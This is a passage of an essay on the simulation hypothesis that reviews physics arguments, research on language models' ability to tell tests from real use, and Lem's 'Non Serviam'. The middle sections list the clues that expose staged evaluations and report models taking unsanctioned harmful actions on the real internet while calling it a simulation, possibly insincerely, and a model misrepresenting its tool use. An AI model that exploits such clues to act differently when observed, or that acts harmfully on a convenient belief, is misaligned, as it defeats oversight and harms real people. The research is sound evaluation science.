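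Campbell and colleagues treat a microprocessor as part of the simulation, so an artificial mind that read the drives might count as apparatus rather than as a player. If so, it would need a conscious observer to carry out the test, and its own failure to see stripes might reveal nothing about how the simulator renders reality for others.

At least one experiment seems to have begun. The press release *New Quantum Experiments to Test Simulation Hypothesis and its Connection to Consciousness* (PRLog, 2024) announced that teams at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, and at an unnamed Canadian university were carrying out the first of five experiments. *Controversial Physicists Say They Are About To Test Whether We're Living In A Simulation* (Felton, 2024) reported that the project had raised money on Kickstarter but that it was unclear which experiment the team had chosen. *TSC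 2026 Speaker* (University of Arizona), a conference page about Campbell, still lists the first results as due in late 2023 or early 2024. Neither team appears to have published results.

### The energy needed to simulate a world

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, asks whether a simulator could supply the energy and power needed to run our world. The paper covers three simulations: the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth that still agrees with observations of high-energy neutrinos. These neutrinos are sensitive to very small distances, which limits how coarse the simulation can be. Vazza concludes that in all three cases the energy or power required is either incompatible with physics or astronomically large.

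A separate, rough calculation shows how such energy requirements arise and how strongly they depend on the level of detail. The Bekenstein bound is an upper limit on the information that a region of a given size and energy can contain. Erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the microwave background, this minimum is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules.

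| What the computer processes | Bits erased | Minimum energy |
|---|---|---|
| The most information the visible universe could contain | 3 × 10¹²⁴ | 10¹⁰² J, about 10³⁰ times all the energy in it |
| The most information the Earth could contain | 10⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁵² J, the mass-energy of about 140,000 Suns |
| 1,000 bits for each of the Earth's 10⁵⁰ atoms | 10⁵³ | 3 × 10³⁰ J, about two hours of the Sun's output |
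| The brains of everyone who has ever lived | 10³⁶ | 3 × 10¹³ J, about seven hours' output from a large power station |

The first three rows give the energy needed to erase every bit once, but a simulation would have to erase bits many times. If it updated each of the Earth's atoms 10¹⁵ times per simulated second, and erased all 1,000 bits per atom each time, one simulated second would take about twenty times as much energy as the Sun will emit in its lifetime. Running the simulation slowly would spread the energy use over a longer period but not reduce the total. A computer that never erased information could in principle avoid this particular energy requirement, but nobody knows how to build one on such a scale.

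The last row uses Bostrom's upper estimate of the operations needed to simulate all human mental history, and assumes each operation erases one bit. It leaves out the environment, which simulators would have to render on demand. Energy limits are therefore a serious objection to simulating the Earth atom by atom, but a much weaker one to simulating minds and what they observe, unless Hossenfelder's doubts about such rendering are justified.

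All the energy limits also assume that the host world, which contains the computer, has physics like ours. The host could instead have a smaller Planck constant, far more available energy, or no minimum energy requirement for erasing information. Vazza accepts this and says that only universes with very different physical properties could produce a version of ours.

The energy argument gives a reason to assign a low prior probability to detailed simulations in hosts like our universe. It isn't a test like the search for a lattice, because an inhabitant can't measure the host's energy supply, and a simulation that used little energy could look the same from inside as one that used a lot. The argument matters most for the idea that our own descendants are simulating their past, because they would live under our physics. Someone who avoids the objection by supposing a very different host can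 no longer use forecasts of human computing power to argue that simulations are common.

Neukart and colleagues make a related argument about chains of simulations, in which each simulated universe contains a computer running the next. They argue that an accurate simulation becomes more complex as the entropy of its universe rises. If the computer is smaller than the universe it simulates and obeys the same laws, it eventually runs out of resources, and every simulation further down the chain stops. They allow exceptions if someone outside intervenes or is not bound by those laws. Inhabitants could not observe their own universe stopping, so Neukart and colleagues propose building chains of simulations and observing them. These experiments could show how chains behave under known physics, but the results would apply to our universe only if the computer supposedly running it resembled those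 in the experiments.

### The argument from undecidability

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, go further and argue that a simulation of our universe is logically impossible. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An algorithmic theory of quantum gravity is a formal system, with a language, a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Space and time emerge from it.
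2. The system is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic.
3. Gödel's theorems therefore apply. Some true statements in the system's language have no proof within it, and the system can't prove its own consistency. A theorem by Alfred Tarski adds that it can't define truth for its own language.
4. Some of the unprovable truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
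5. Every fact needs an adequate explanation, so a complete theory must include something non-algorithmic. The paper adds a "truth predicate", which certifies true statements that no algorithm could list, and holds that this predicate exists in nature.
6. Every simulation runs an algorithm, so none can reproduce the non-algorithmic part of nature.
7. Our universe is therefore not a simulation.

In Castanet's *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation*, Faizal argues more briefly that simulations follow programmed rules, but reality at its most fundamental level does not. The paper cites several undecidable problems in physics as support. No algorithm can determine for every quantum system of a certain type whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next, or whether it will settle into thermal equilibrium.

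In *Provability vs. Execution*, a comment published in December 2025, Redden objects that the argument confuses what a system can prove with what a computer can run. Redden's example is Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives a step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. These rules can imitate any computer, so no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. But a computer can always calculate the next step by counting each cell's live neighbours.

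A program can run a pattern that never settles down even if nobody can prove that it never will. The program doesn't need a proof or a truth predicate to do this, because its ordinary rules keep changing the pattern. The physical examples work the same way. The theorem about energy gaps, for instance, concerns idealised systems of unlimited size, and an algorithm can approximate the energy levels of any finite piece to any desired accuracy.

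The argument therefore fails at step 5, the claim that unprovable facts require something non-algorithmic in nature. Gödel's theorem implies that no single list of axioms yields every arithmetical truth, but not that any physical process does something a computer can't. Faizal and colleagues assume what they needed to show by adding a non-algorithmic component to their theory and then observing that no algorithm can reproduce the result.

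Step 4 is also doubtful. The truths in Gödel's theorem are statements about numbers, and the paper doesn't derive any black hole's state from one. It cites Chaitin's work to claim that every sufficiently complex statement is undecidable. That is false, because "n = n" is provable for every number n, however long n's shortest description is. Chaitin's theorem concerns proofs that something is complex, and a program can store and use a complex sequence without proving anything about it. If a black hole has a finite microscopic state, a simulator could include that state in the initial data.

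Redden points out that the argument would work if nature performed hypercomputation, meaning that some physical process computes what no ordinary computer can. For example, the universe might have to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next. There is no evidence that nature does anything like this. But Redden's objection doesn't prove that physics is computable, so it leaves the simulation hypothesis open without supporting it. It is unclear whether Faizal and colleagues have replied.

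Hypercomputation would be hard to confirm even if it existed. Suppose scientists found an object that seemed to answer correctly whether any given program would ever halt. They could check some answers by running programs that halted or proving that others never would. But they could check only finitely many, and an ordinary computer could give the same answers from a stored list. A long run of correct answers to very hard questions might still make hypercomputation the most plausible explanation. Those answers would then be strong evidence against a simulation on an ordinary computer, but not against one run by a host that could also perform hypercomputation.

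## What language models can tell about staged environments

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers can measure it by asking models to judge many cases and counting the mistakes, because they know which cases are tests, whereas nobody can check whether our universe is simulated. These measurements are the best available evidence about how artificial minds handle a simulation hypothesis, but they all concern local simulations.

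### Sorting transcripts

Most of these measurements use transcripts of finished conversations or tasks. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 of them, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve language models judged the transcripts by answering up to five questions about each one, such as whether the person making the request needed the answer or wanted to measure the model's performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. A question that works well on one model can work badly on another, so the researchers chose each model's questions separately from a pool of 20.

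AUROC summarises each judge's performance. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The twelve judges ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each family of closed-source models, which only their developer can run, the newest model did best. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87.

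A question that mentions tests may make a judge more suspicious of every transcript. AUROC partly corrects for this, because raising all scores equally doesn't change their order, but AUROC doesn't help if the question raises suspicion mainly about ambiguous transcripts. The method also assumes that judges answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not check.

A judge can give a session a high score without noticing signs of a test. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding sessions involving each of the six. None of these sessions was a test, so the scores should not have depended on which model had written the replies, but the writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variance. Sessions written by Claude Opus models averaged 0.41, those by GPT models 0.53 and those by Gemini models 0.60. Li and colleagues traced most of this effect to writing style. If a collection of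 transcripts contained real sessions from Claude and tests from Gemini, a judge could sort them quite well by style alone.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about a task's purpose or its origin. GPT-5.4 almost never identified measuring a model as the motive behind two sets of realistic work tasks. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it chose a test more than 89% of the time. It could apparently recognise a test without attributing a tester's purpose to the task.

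### What a flag is worth

Bayes' rule requires the rates at which a particular verdict occurs in tests and in real use, which AUROC alone doesn't provide. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured both rates at OpenAI. They had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and flag those that seemed to come from a test. It flagged 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations and between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in every category of traditional test, including mathematics problems, programming tasks and tests of whether a model would scheme.

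The detector relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms came from similar requests by real users who were informally trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

The researchers also tried a more realistic kind of test, which they call deployment simulation. They cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and have a model write the next reply, in order to predict, before a new model is released, how often it will misbehave. To measure evaluation awareness, they had GPT-5.2 replay real conversations that people had had with it. Three rates in the replays were each within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use: how often the detector raised a flag, how often the model wrote that it was in a test, and how often it reasoned about whoever was overseeing it.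 The likelihood ratio of a flag, for a replay over real use, is therefore at most 2.6 and may be closer to 1.

Suppose 1% of an assistant's conversations are tests, so the prior odds of a test are 1 to 99. For a traditional test, the likelihood ratio of a flag is about 100 / 5.38, or 18.6. The posterior odds are then 18.6 to 99, so a flagged conversation has about a 16% chance of being a test.

| Kind of test | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability of a test after a flag | Probability of a test after no flag |
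|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | about 18.5 | about 16% | about 0.01% or less |
| Replay of a real conversation | at most 2.6 | under 3% | about 1% |

The probability that a flagged conversation is a test is only 16% because real conversations far outnumber tests. Out of 10,000 conversations, 100 would be tests, and the detector would flag nearly all of them, but it would also flag about 530 of the 9,900 real ones. The 1% prior is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If half of a model's conversations were tests, as might happen before its release, the probability would be about 95%.

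The table treats the two kinds of test separately, but an assistant may not know which kind its operators use. If the 1% is split equally between them, a conversation without a flag lowers the probability of a test only to about 0.5%, nearly all of it from replays. Similarly, in the earlier example with perfect and glitchy simulations, normal results ruled out only the glitchy ones.

Running the detector again on the same transcript wouldn't justify multiplying by 18.5 a second time, because a homework question that looks like an exam on the first reading will probably look like one on the second.

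### Why replays are convincing

In a replay, GPT-5.2 reads the same messages that it read in the real conversation, then writes a new reply. Nothing in those messages can be evidence of a test, because they all come from real use. The replay also ends after one reply, so nobody has to work out how the user would have responded. This avoids the problem with lamp C, which behaved normally until someone tried the right series of inputs. The main exception is when the model uses a tool, such as a web search, because something then has to supply the result.

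The replays were still not perfect copies of real use. One behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Their replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the true figure after release was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the system that serves real users. OpenAI could detect the error because it had hundreds of thousands of conversations to count, and a model inside one conversation has no such record.

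Longer tasks are harder to stage. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times, and each result has to fit with what the agent has already done. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a language model simulate the results of tool calls. They then gave GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. After these additions, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

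This is parity against one observer, which is much weaker than computational indistinguishability, which requires that no realistic observer can tell the real and simulated sessions apart. GPT-5.4 also only read the sessions, while an agent inside one could have asked for another file or run a different command. Williams and colleagues say that the original session is less useful to the simulator when a new model takes a very different path. But GPT-5.4 could compare the simulated continuation with a real one, which an agent at work cannot do.

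### Clues from the task and clues from the setting

A model may still detect a test in a convincing environment if the task is unusual. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), separated the effects of environment and task. Researchers there summarised tasks from coding sessions in which the institute's staff had used Anthropic's Claude Code. Another model then simulated the user and the computer while the model under test did the same tasks. When shown a real session and a staged one, most models did worse than chance at picking out the test. The best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

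The same software also staged tasks that gave models a chance to sabotage AI safety research. These were much easier to recognise as tests, even though the software imitated the user and the computer in the same way. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, to distinguish it from awareness caused by flaws in the environment.

Task-driven awareness works like the large company's letterhead, which was evidence of a script even though the script was perfect. A model may know that researchers stage opportunities for sabotage far more often than such opportunities arise in ordinary work, so the task itself is evidence of a test. Making the messages more realistic can't remove this clue. The clue would also lead a model given the same task in real use to wrongly suspect a test.

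Agents also notice faults in the setting. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put language models in charge of life support on a simulated lunar base with a crew of four. In early runs the agents worked out that the base was simulated and gave their reasons:

- Equipment readings were zero at the start of the first shift, because the simulated plant had not yet run.
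- Sensor times counted up from zero instead of giving a calendar date.
- The crew had placeholder names.
- Two readings taken one after the other had exactly the same time.
- One agent recognised the simulation software, which came from NASA research, by its sensor names and style of reporting.

Most of these faults could have other explanations. A new plant also starts from zero, and a real sensor can have a broken clock. The faults are evidence for a simulation because they are more common in hastily built simulations. Habdank could remove each fault once an agent had pointed it out.

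After the corrections, mentions of simulations in the agents' written reports fell to three of 672 episodes, and in those three the agent never claimed to be in one. In the reasoning that some models write before acting, however, Grok 4.7 used a word such as "simulation" during the first six shifts in 75% of its episodes, compared with 8% for the older Grok 4.6. The rate ranged from 3% to 34% among versions of GPT-6.

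Grok 4.7 nearly always first used such a word during its first shift. This suggests that it was already suspicious or became so because of the task, rather than growing suspicious as it noticed faults. The task could raise suspicion because putting a language model in charge of a lunar base would be odd outside a test. Counting words is a crude method, though, and Habdank points out that an agent may mention simulation because it is thinking about the plant as a model. Taraz and colleagues report that agents also often mentioned being tested in a more ordinary setting, an imitation of a company's Slack workspace.

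### Available evidence and actual belief

OpenAI's detector reads finished transcripts, so its success shows how much evidence a transcript contains, not what the acting model believed. The acting model has seen only the transcript so far, has a task to do, and usually isn't asked whether the task is real. The detector flagged at least 98.9% of the transcripts from alignment tests, but GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in such a test only 1.2% to 26.8% of the time, depending on the group of tests.

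A model may also represent something it doesn't mention. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They used 16 pairs of similar sentences, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to find a direction in this activity that separated the two kinds. At each model's best layer, this direction also separated real chat messages from questions in an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7.

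At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions gave no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal measure was barely correlated with what the model wrote about the same question. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activity towards the evaluator side, the models they tried wrote about being tested more often. So the direction can affect what a model writes, even though it poorly predicts when a model will mention a test. It isn't clear that the direction represents a belief about being tested, because real chats and test questions also differ in subject and style, and it may partly track those differences.

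A model may notice a test without mentioning it, and it may rely on bad reasoning when it says its surroundings are simulated.

### When Gemini 3 mistook news for fiction

A mind can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. The best-known case is Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025 with training data that ended in 2024. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a newsletter writer who asked the model to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. Summaries of its reasoning showed that it considered the whole newsletter fictional. Around the same time, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it rejected all the evidence he offered.

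| What Gemini 3 received | How it explained this |
|---|---|
| Instructions that gave the date as 18 November 2025 | The date belonged to an imagined future |
| References to OpenAI's GPT-5 | GPT-5 was not a real model |
| Karpathy's assurance that it was 2025 | He was playing a trick or a joke |
| News articles and images from 2025 | Someone had fabricated them |

In another chat, Gemini 3 denied in its reasoning that Gemini 3 existed. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model was offline during Karpathy's first attempts and accepted the date once it had live information. Even with web access, Gemini 3 was still sometimes describing real search results as simulated in February 2026, and it took the current date in its instructions as a further sign of a test. It nearly always gave a reasonable answer in the end.

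The date should not have made Gemini 3 suspicious. People use a model after its training has ended, so almost every real conversation happens at a date the training data doesn't cover. If 99% of real conversations and half of staged ones give such a date, the likelihood ratio for staging is 0.5 / 0.99, or about 0.5, so seeing the date should roughly halve the odds that the conversation is staged. The model seems to have judged the date by how rare such dates were in its training data instead of how common they are in use.

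The model made a different mistake with the articles. If a tester would fabricate whatever was needed, an article from 2025 is about as probable in a test as in real use, so seeing one should make the model neither more nor less suspicious. The assumption also becomes less plausible as the material grows, because a fabricator has to keep every article and image consistent with the others. This may be why live information persuaded the model when a handful of articles had not. The model could choose its own searches, and a fabricator would have needed a convincing answer to each one.

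### Whether later models do the same

Some later models have made the same mistake for similar reasons. In the cybersecurity incidents from Anthropic's July 2026 report, the models were also wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 briefly recognised that it might be on the real internet but then dismissed the idea, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026 and partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections. It also mistook automated scanners run by real security companies for scripted characters in the exercise.

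Anthropic later tested whether the model could have read this evidence correctly. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

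This comparison exaggerates the error somewhat. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each result was real, and the copies had not read the instruction that ruled out internet access. That instruction justified a high prior for a simulation. Suppose it justified odds of 99 to 1, and each independent result was three times as probable on the real internet. After one such result, the odds of a simulation would still be 33 to 1. After five, they would be 99 to 243, a probability of about 29%. It can be right to dismiss a single contrary result, but a mind that weighs each new result against its original prior, ignoring the earlier ones, will never change its conclusion. The results in the incident weren't independent, so each deserved less weight, but the model took more than 1,800 actions and so had many chances to gather evidence.

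An unreleased Anthropic model investigated the question much more carefully and still got it wrong. It found that a security certificate exactly matched the genuine public one, which pointed to the real internet. But a well-known public file store seemed to be missing, and some replies came back faster than it thought possible, so it decided it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while the original judged that 31% did. When the researchers replayed the investigation, the model concluded it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the first result was not just bad luck.

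A good enough replica of the internet would include the certificate too, so the certificate alone could not rule one out. The better objection was that a replica was unlikely to begin with, since copying the whole internet would be enormously difficult and leaving a connection open by mistake is an ordinary error. The model gave up the replica idea much later, when it recognised the name of a real company.

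It is hard to know how sincere these conclusions were. Both models could continue their task only if the systems they had reached were part of the exercise, which gave them a reason to conclude that they were in a simulation. When the researchers presented their question as private, Mythos 5 admitted 27% of the time that its actions might have real effects, compared with 13% otherwise. Its internal activity also contained hints that it sometimes registered its surroundings as real while writing that they were simulated, though the tools used to interpret this activity can produce false readings. Anthropic now says that its first report relied too heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which agents with internet access took unsanctioned actions against real people, and gives mixed evidence on how far they believed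 they were in a fictional test.

The newest models in Anthropic's assessment, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. That is encouraging, but it is difficult to check whether they would recognise the real internet. Anthropic ran both models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. They took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating, this time correctly, that their environment was simulated. A staged copy can show what a model does when it believes it is in a simulation, but not whether it would drop that belief if it were false.

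### Why these results don't extend to whole universes

All these measurements depend on cases where somebody knows the answer. OpenAI could calculate that its detector flags 5.38% of real conversations because it knew which conversations were real. We have no comparable set of universes known to be simulated or unsimulated. If a language model classified our universe as simulated, we could not measure how often such classifications are wrong, so we would have no likelihood ratio to put into Bayes' rule.

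Clues such as a frozen clock depend on knowing what the environment is meant to imitate, and the inhabitants of a global simulation have no original to compare their world with. Newer models may be better at recognising tests partly because their training data contains more descriptions of tests that people in this world have built. The data contains nothing comparable about simulated universes.

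A model can correctly judge whether it is in a local simulation, such as a staged conversation, without knowing whether the whole world is simulated. When OpenAI labels a conversation as real, the label means that an actual ChatGPT user wrote the messages. That label would still be correct if the user, the company and its computers were all part of a simulation.

Mistakes about local simulations can also be discovered. Gemini 3 eventually searched the web, and Anthropic's researchers could compare what their models had written with records of the systems those models had actually reached. But a mind that was wrong about whether its universe was simulated could not look outside that universe to check.

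## What a mind can infer about its creators

Evidence that an environment is staged doesn't show who staged it. An AI office assistant could be certain that a script generates the messages it receives without knowing whether the script's author works for the company that trained the assistant, for a customer or for a university. It could also know a great deal about that company and still be unable to tell whether today's messages are real. A mind therefore needs separate evidence about its makers, and how much it can get depends mainly on whether they belong to a world it can study.

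### Lem's personoids

"Non Serviam" (1971), a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, is about minds that cannot study their maker at all. It is written as a review of an invented book by a Professor Dobb, who works in "personetics", the creation of thinking beings called personoids inside a computer. Personoids have language and emotions but no bodies, and their world consists of mathematics instead of physical space. Dobb starts with six of them and listens to the population for eight years, while 2,000 to 2,500 years pass inside the machine. He never interferes in their discussions or tells them that he exists.

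From the eighth generation on, the personoids have the idea of a single, personal creator. One of them, EDAN 197, rediscovers Pascal's wager. A believer loses nothing of importance if there is no God and gains eternal life if there is one, so it pays to believe. A later personoid, ADAN 300, replies as follows:

1. The wager requires a God who wants love and service. A God who merely created the world would not be enough.
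2. An all-powerful God could make his existence as certain as that of the objects the personoids perceive. If he exists, he has chosen not to, and has left both believers and unbelievers with reasonable arguments.
3. No just court would convict someone for denying the existence of a thing whose existence is uncertain. A just God therefore can't punish unbelievers.
4. If God punishes them anyway, he isn't perfectly just, and then anything may follow.

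ADAN defends the last step with the rule that a contradiction implies every statement. In a commentary on the story, de Ruiter (1983) points out that it isn't contradictory to say that God either is just and doesn't punish or punishes and isn't just. The contradiction appears only if we add the premise that God must be perfectly just. Barnouw (1979), in *Science Fiction as a Model for Probabilistic Worlds*, gives a reading that doesn't need the rule, in which a God who ignores justice might equally well punish believers and reward unbelievers. That possibility is enough to defeat the wager, because the wager works only if we know what the maker rewards.

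The other personoids defend the creator. NAAD suggests that God may want faith to take precedence over logic. ADAN thinks giving creatures a logic and then demanding that they sacrifice it would be incoherent. He also rejects miracles as a way for God to reveal himself, because a miracle looks like a correction and a perfect creation would need none. When EDNA asks whether love could resolve the difficulty, he answers that one can love without knowing whether the love is returned, but not without knowing whether the beloved exists. He concludes that the personoids owe a creator nothing. Their duties to each other rest on mutual agreement and would be the same with or without a creator.

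Dobb accepts this argument, at least as far as it applies to him. He could attach an "afterlife" to the computer and reward believers there, but he thinks punishing the others would be villainous. A colleague suggests that he reveal himself. Dobb refuses because it would look as though he wanted something in return. He expects his university to eventually make him switch off the machine, and says he can only delay this.

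### What silence shows

ADAN is mainly concerned with what creatures owe their maker, but he also treats the maker's silence as evidence. Three hundred generations of silence have a probability of 1 if there is no maker or if the maker, like Dobb, has decided never to make contact, so the likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is 1. Silence counts only against makers who would probably have spoken by now, such as one who wants to be worshipped and is fair enough to provide proof first.

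ADAN goes further and suspects that a God who hasn't provided certainty may not be all-powerful. This would be a mistake about Dobb, who can enlarge the personoids' world, slow down its time and change how they perceive it. He keeps quiet because of his research method and his sense of shame. He also has limits, including his superiors and the electricity bill, but they don't explain his silence, and the personoids couldn't guess them.

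ADAN may also overestimate what a maker could prove. Suppose Dobb spoke to the personoids and doubled the size of their universe to show that he had created it. They would have excellent evidence that someone controlled their world, but much weaker evidence that the speaker had created it, since an intruder who had taken over the computer could do the same. Nor would the doubling show that the speaker was honest about anything else.

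Barnouw compares ADAN with Philo, the sceptic in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*. Philo suggests that our world might be the first clumsy attempt of an infant god, or the work of several gods together. His point is that if we know only that something made the world, we lack almost everything we would need to predict what the maker would make.

### Sober on design

Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, develops this point into a general account of testing. He criticizes the claim that an intelligent designer made complex features of living things, such as the vertebrate eye. The claim implies that vertebrates have eyes, but so does every rival account of how they got them. It implies nothing about what kind of eye to expect without further assumptions about the designer's goals and abilities.

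In terms of likelihoods, let O be an observation and let A₁, A₂ and so on be the possible combinations of aims and abilities. Then

P(O | designer) = P(O | designer, A₁) × P(A₁ | designer) + P(O | designer, A₂) × P(A₂ | designer) + …

If we specify a designer's aims and abilities, we can often say how probable O would be. But we may have no basis for choosing the weights, such as P(A₁ | designer).

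Lem's story contains a possible clue to illustrate this. The computer has room for only a hundred personoids, so the experimenters periodically remove the surplus. Suppose the personoids notice that their population never stays above 100, and assign the following invented probabilities to a fixed limit of this kind:

| Hypothesis | Probability of a fixed limit | Likelihood ratio against no maker |
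|---|---|---|
| No maker | 0.1 | 1 |
| A maker with little computer memory | 0.4 | 4 |
| A maker with plenty of memory | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The limit supports the existence of a maker only if the personoids think that a maker, if one exists, has more than about a 21% chance of being short of memory. They have no evidence in their world about whether this is so. They should not infer from the limit itself that the maker's computer is small, because the same reasoning could make any observation support a maker.

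Sober rules this out by requiring independent support for auxiliary assumptions. The reasons for accepting them must not depend on the theory under test or on the observation used to test it. His argument for the second condition applies to any theory N and any observation O. Once we have observed O, we know that either N is false or O is true. If we add that statement to N, the two together imply O, so N appears to have predicted it. By this method, the theory that a teapot created the personoids would predict the limit of 100.

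The requirement also applies to critics of design. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that no competent designer would have given the panda its "thumb", a crude spur of bone that it uses to strip bamboo. Creationists reply that Gould doesn't know what a designer would have wanted for pandas. Sober thinks this is a good reply, but that it leaves creationists unable to say what their own hypothesis predicts. An artificial mind that notices a flaw in its reasoning should likewise not assume it knows what its maker wanted. The flaw is evidence against a maker who wanted flawless reasoning and could produce it, but perhaps not against one who wanted to make a product quickly and cheaply.

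Specifying the creator's aims can make a creator hypothesis testable. Sober's example is an all-powerful being whose top priority was that everything should be purple, which we can refute by observing things of other colors. ADAN's argument about justice is similar because its hypothesis includes God's justice. However, refuting such a hypothesis does not rule out any other kind of creator.

Learning how a world came about may not reveal whether it had a creator either. Defenders of design sometimes say that their view would be refuted if purely physical causes turned out to produce complex information. Sober replies that a mindless printing press produces newspapers, and that someone who believes in a designer can always look for one further back. Lem explored the same idea in another story, *Professor A. Dońda*, in which computers hold so much information that it turns into matter and creates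 a tiny new universe. Sierotowicz (2025), in *Who Created the World(s) and How?*, interprets the story as a thought experiment showing that even the true mechanism of creation would imply neither that God exists nor that God doesn't. The story also suggests that a world's makers may have had no purpose for it, since the people whose computers caused the new universe mostly had no idea that they were making one.

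### Archaeologists and alien signals

An obvious objection is that scientists do infer makers they know very little about. Archaeologists recognise tools from societies that left no other trace, and astronomers search for signals from civilisations nobody has met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* describes such inferences as potentially uncontroversial, or even nearly trivial. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (Boudry and Leuridan, 2011) makes a related objection to Sober, arguing that his restriction on auxiliary assumptions would also rule out some clearly valid everyday reasoning. On Boudry and Leuridan's account, the biological design argument fails because it conflicts with the evidence, not because it is untestable.

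Archaeologists can meet Sober's requirement. Someone who finds a watch on a heath has already learned about human goals and abilities from other people, rather than from the watch. An archaeologist similarly knows that humans need to cut meat and can chip flint, even if they don't know what a particular stone was for.

The alien case is harder because the makers aren't human. Suppose a radio telescope receives a long list of prime numbers. If natural sources would produce such a signal with probability 10⁻⁹, and aliens with a transmitter would do so with probability at least 10⁻⁴, then the likelihood ratio is at least 100,000 in favour of aliens. A lower bound on the second probability is enough, so we don't need to know exactly what the aliens want. We have some basis for such a bound, because we know of one species that builds transmitters and teaches its young about prime numbers, and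 because aliens would have to work with the same physics.

Sober's requirement is therefore too strict if it demands detailed knowledge of a maker's aims, but reasonable if it demands only some independent grounds for thinking that the observation isn't negligibly probable on the design hypothesis. A hypothesis about aliens can meet that weaker demand. It is much less clear that a hypothesis about a maker of whole universes can, since we have no other examples of such makers and can't assume that our physics constrains them. Showing that the observation is very improbable without a maker doesn't help, because it might be even more improbable with one.

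### Makers who leave records

Language models are in a far better position than the personoids to learn about their creators. Their training data includes company announcements, research papers, job advertisements, court filings and complaints that describe the people who build language models and what those people want from the models. Most of this is independent support in Sober's sense, because people wrote it without knowing what a particular model would later observe.

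Suppose the office assistant finds a private message that creates a three-way conflict like those studied in Trilemma, and wonders whether researchers built its workspace. The assistant may have read about Trilemma and about many real offices where nobody planted such messages, whereas the personoids would have had to invent the aims of any researchers. If it estimates that 40% of staged workspaces contain a three-way conflict and 2% of real working days do, the likelihood ratio is 20 in favor of a staged workspace. These figures are invented, but the assistant could use published descriptions of tests and ordinary records of office life to support or correct them.

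In one real case, an agent on a simulated lunar base recognised NASA research software from the names of the sensors. This inference was sound because the agent knew NASA's habits from other sources. But an independent researcher, not NASA, had staged the test by reusing the software, so the agent had identified who made the software but not who was using it or why. Local creators often use other people's parts, so a mind has to ask separately who wrote the software, who trained the model and who set the current task.

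A mind whose makers share its world can also check its conclusions about them, whereas Lem's personoids could only argue with each other. An assistant with web access could compare its maker's account of itself with those of journalists, customers and rival companies.

### Naming the wrong maker

Some models still name the wrong company as their developer, an error known as identity confusion. This has at least two ordinary explanations. The model's training text may contain many conversations in which another company's assistant introduces itself. Or a business that rents the model may instruct it to use a different name, in which case the model may be following instructions rather than making a mistake.

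A model's training also ends before its release, so the training data usually describes its predecessors and competitors better than the model itself. In an extreme example, Gemini 3 denied in its reasoning that Gemini 3 existed. Its makers were well documented, but its training data predated the name "Gemini 3".

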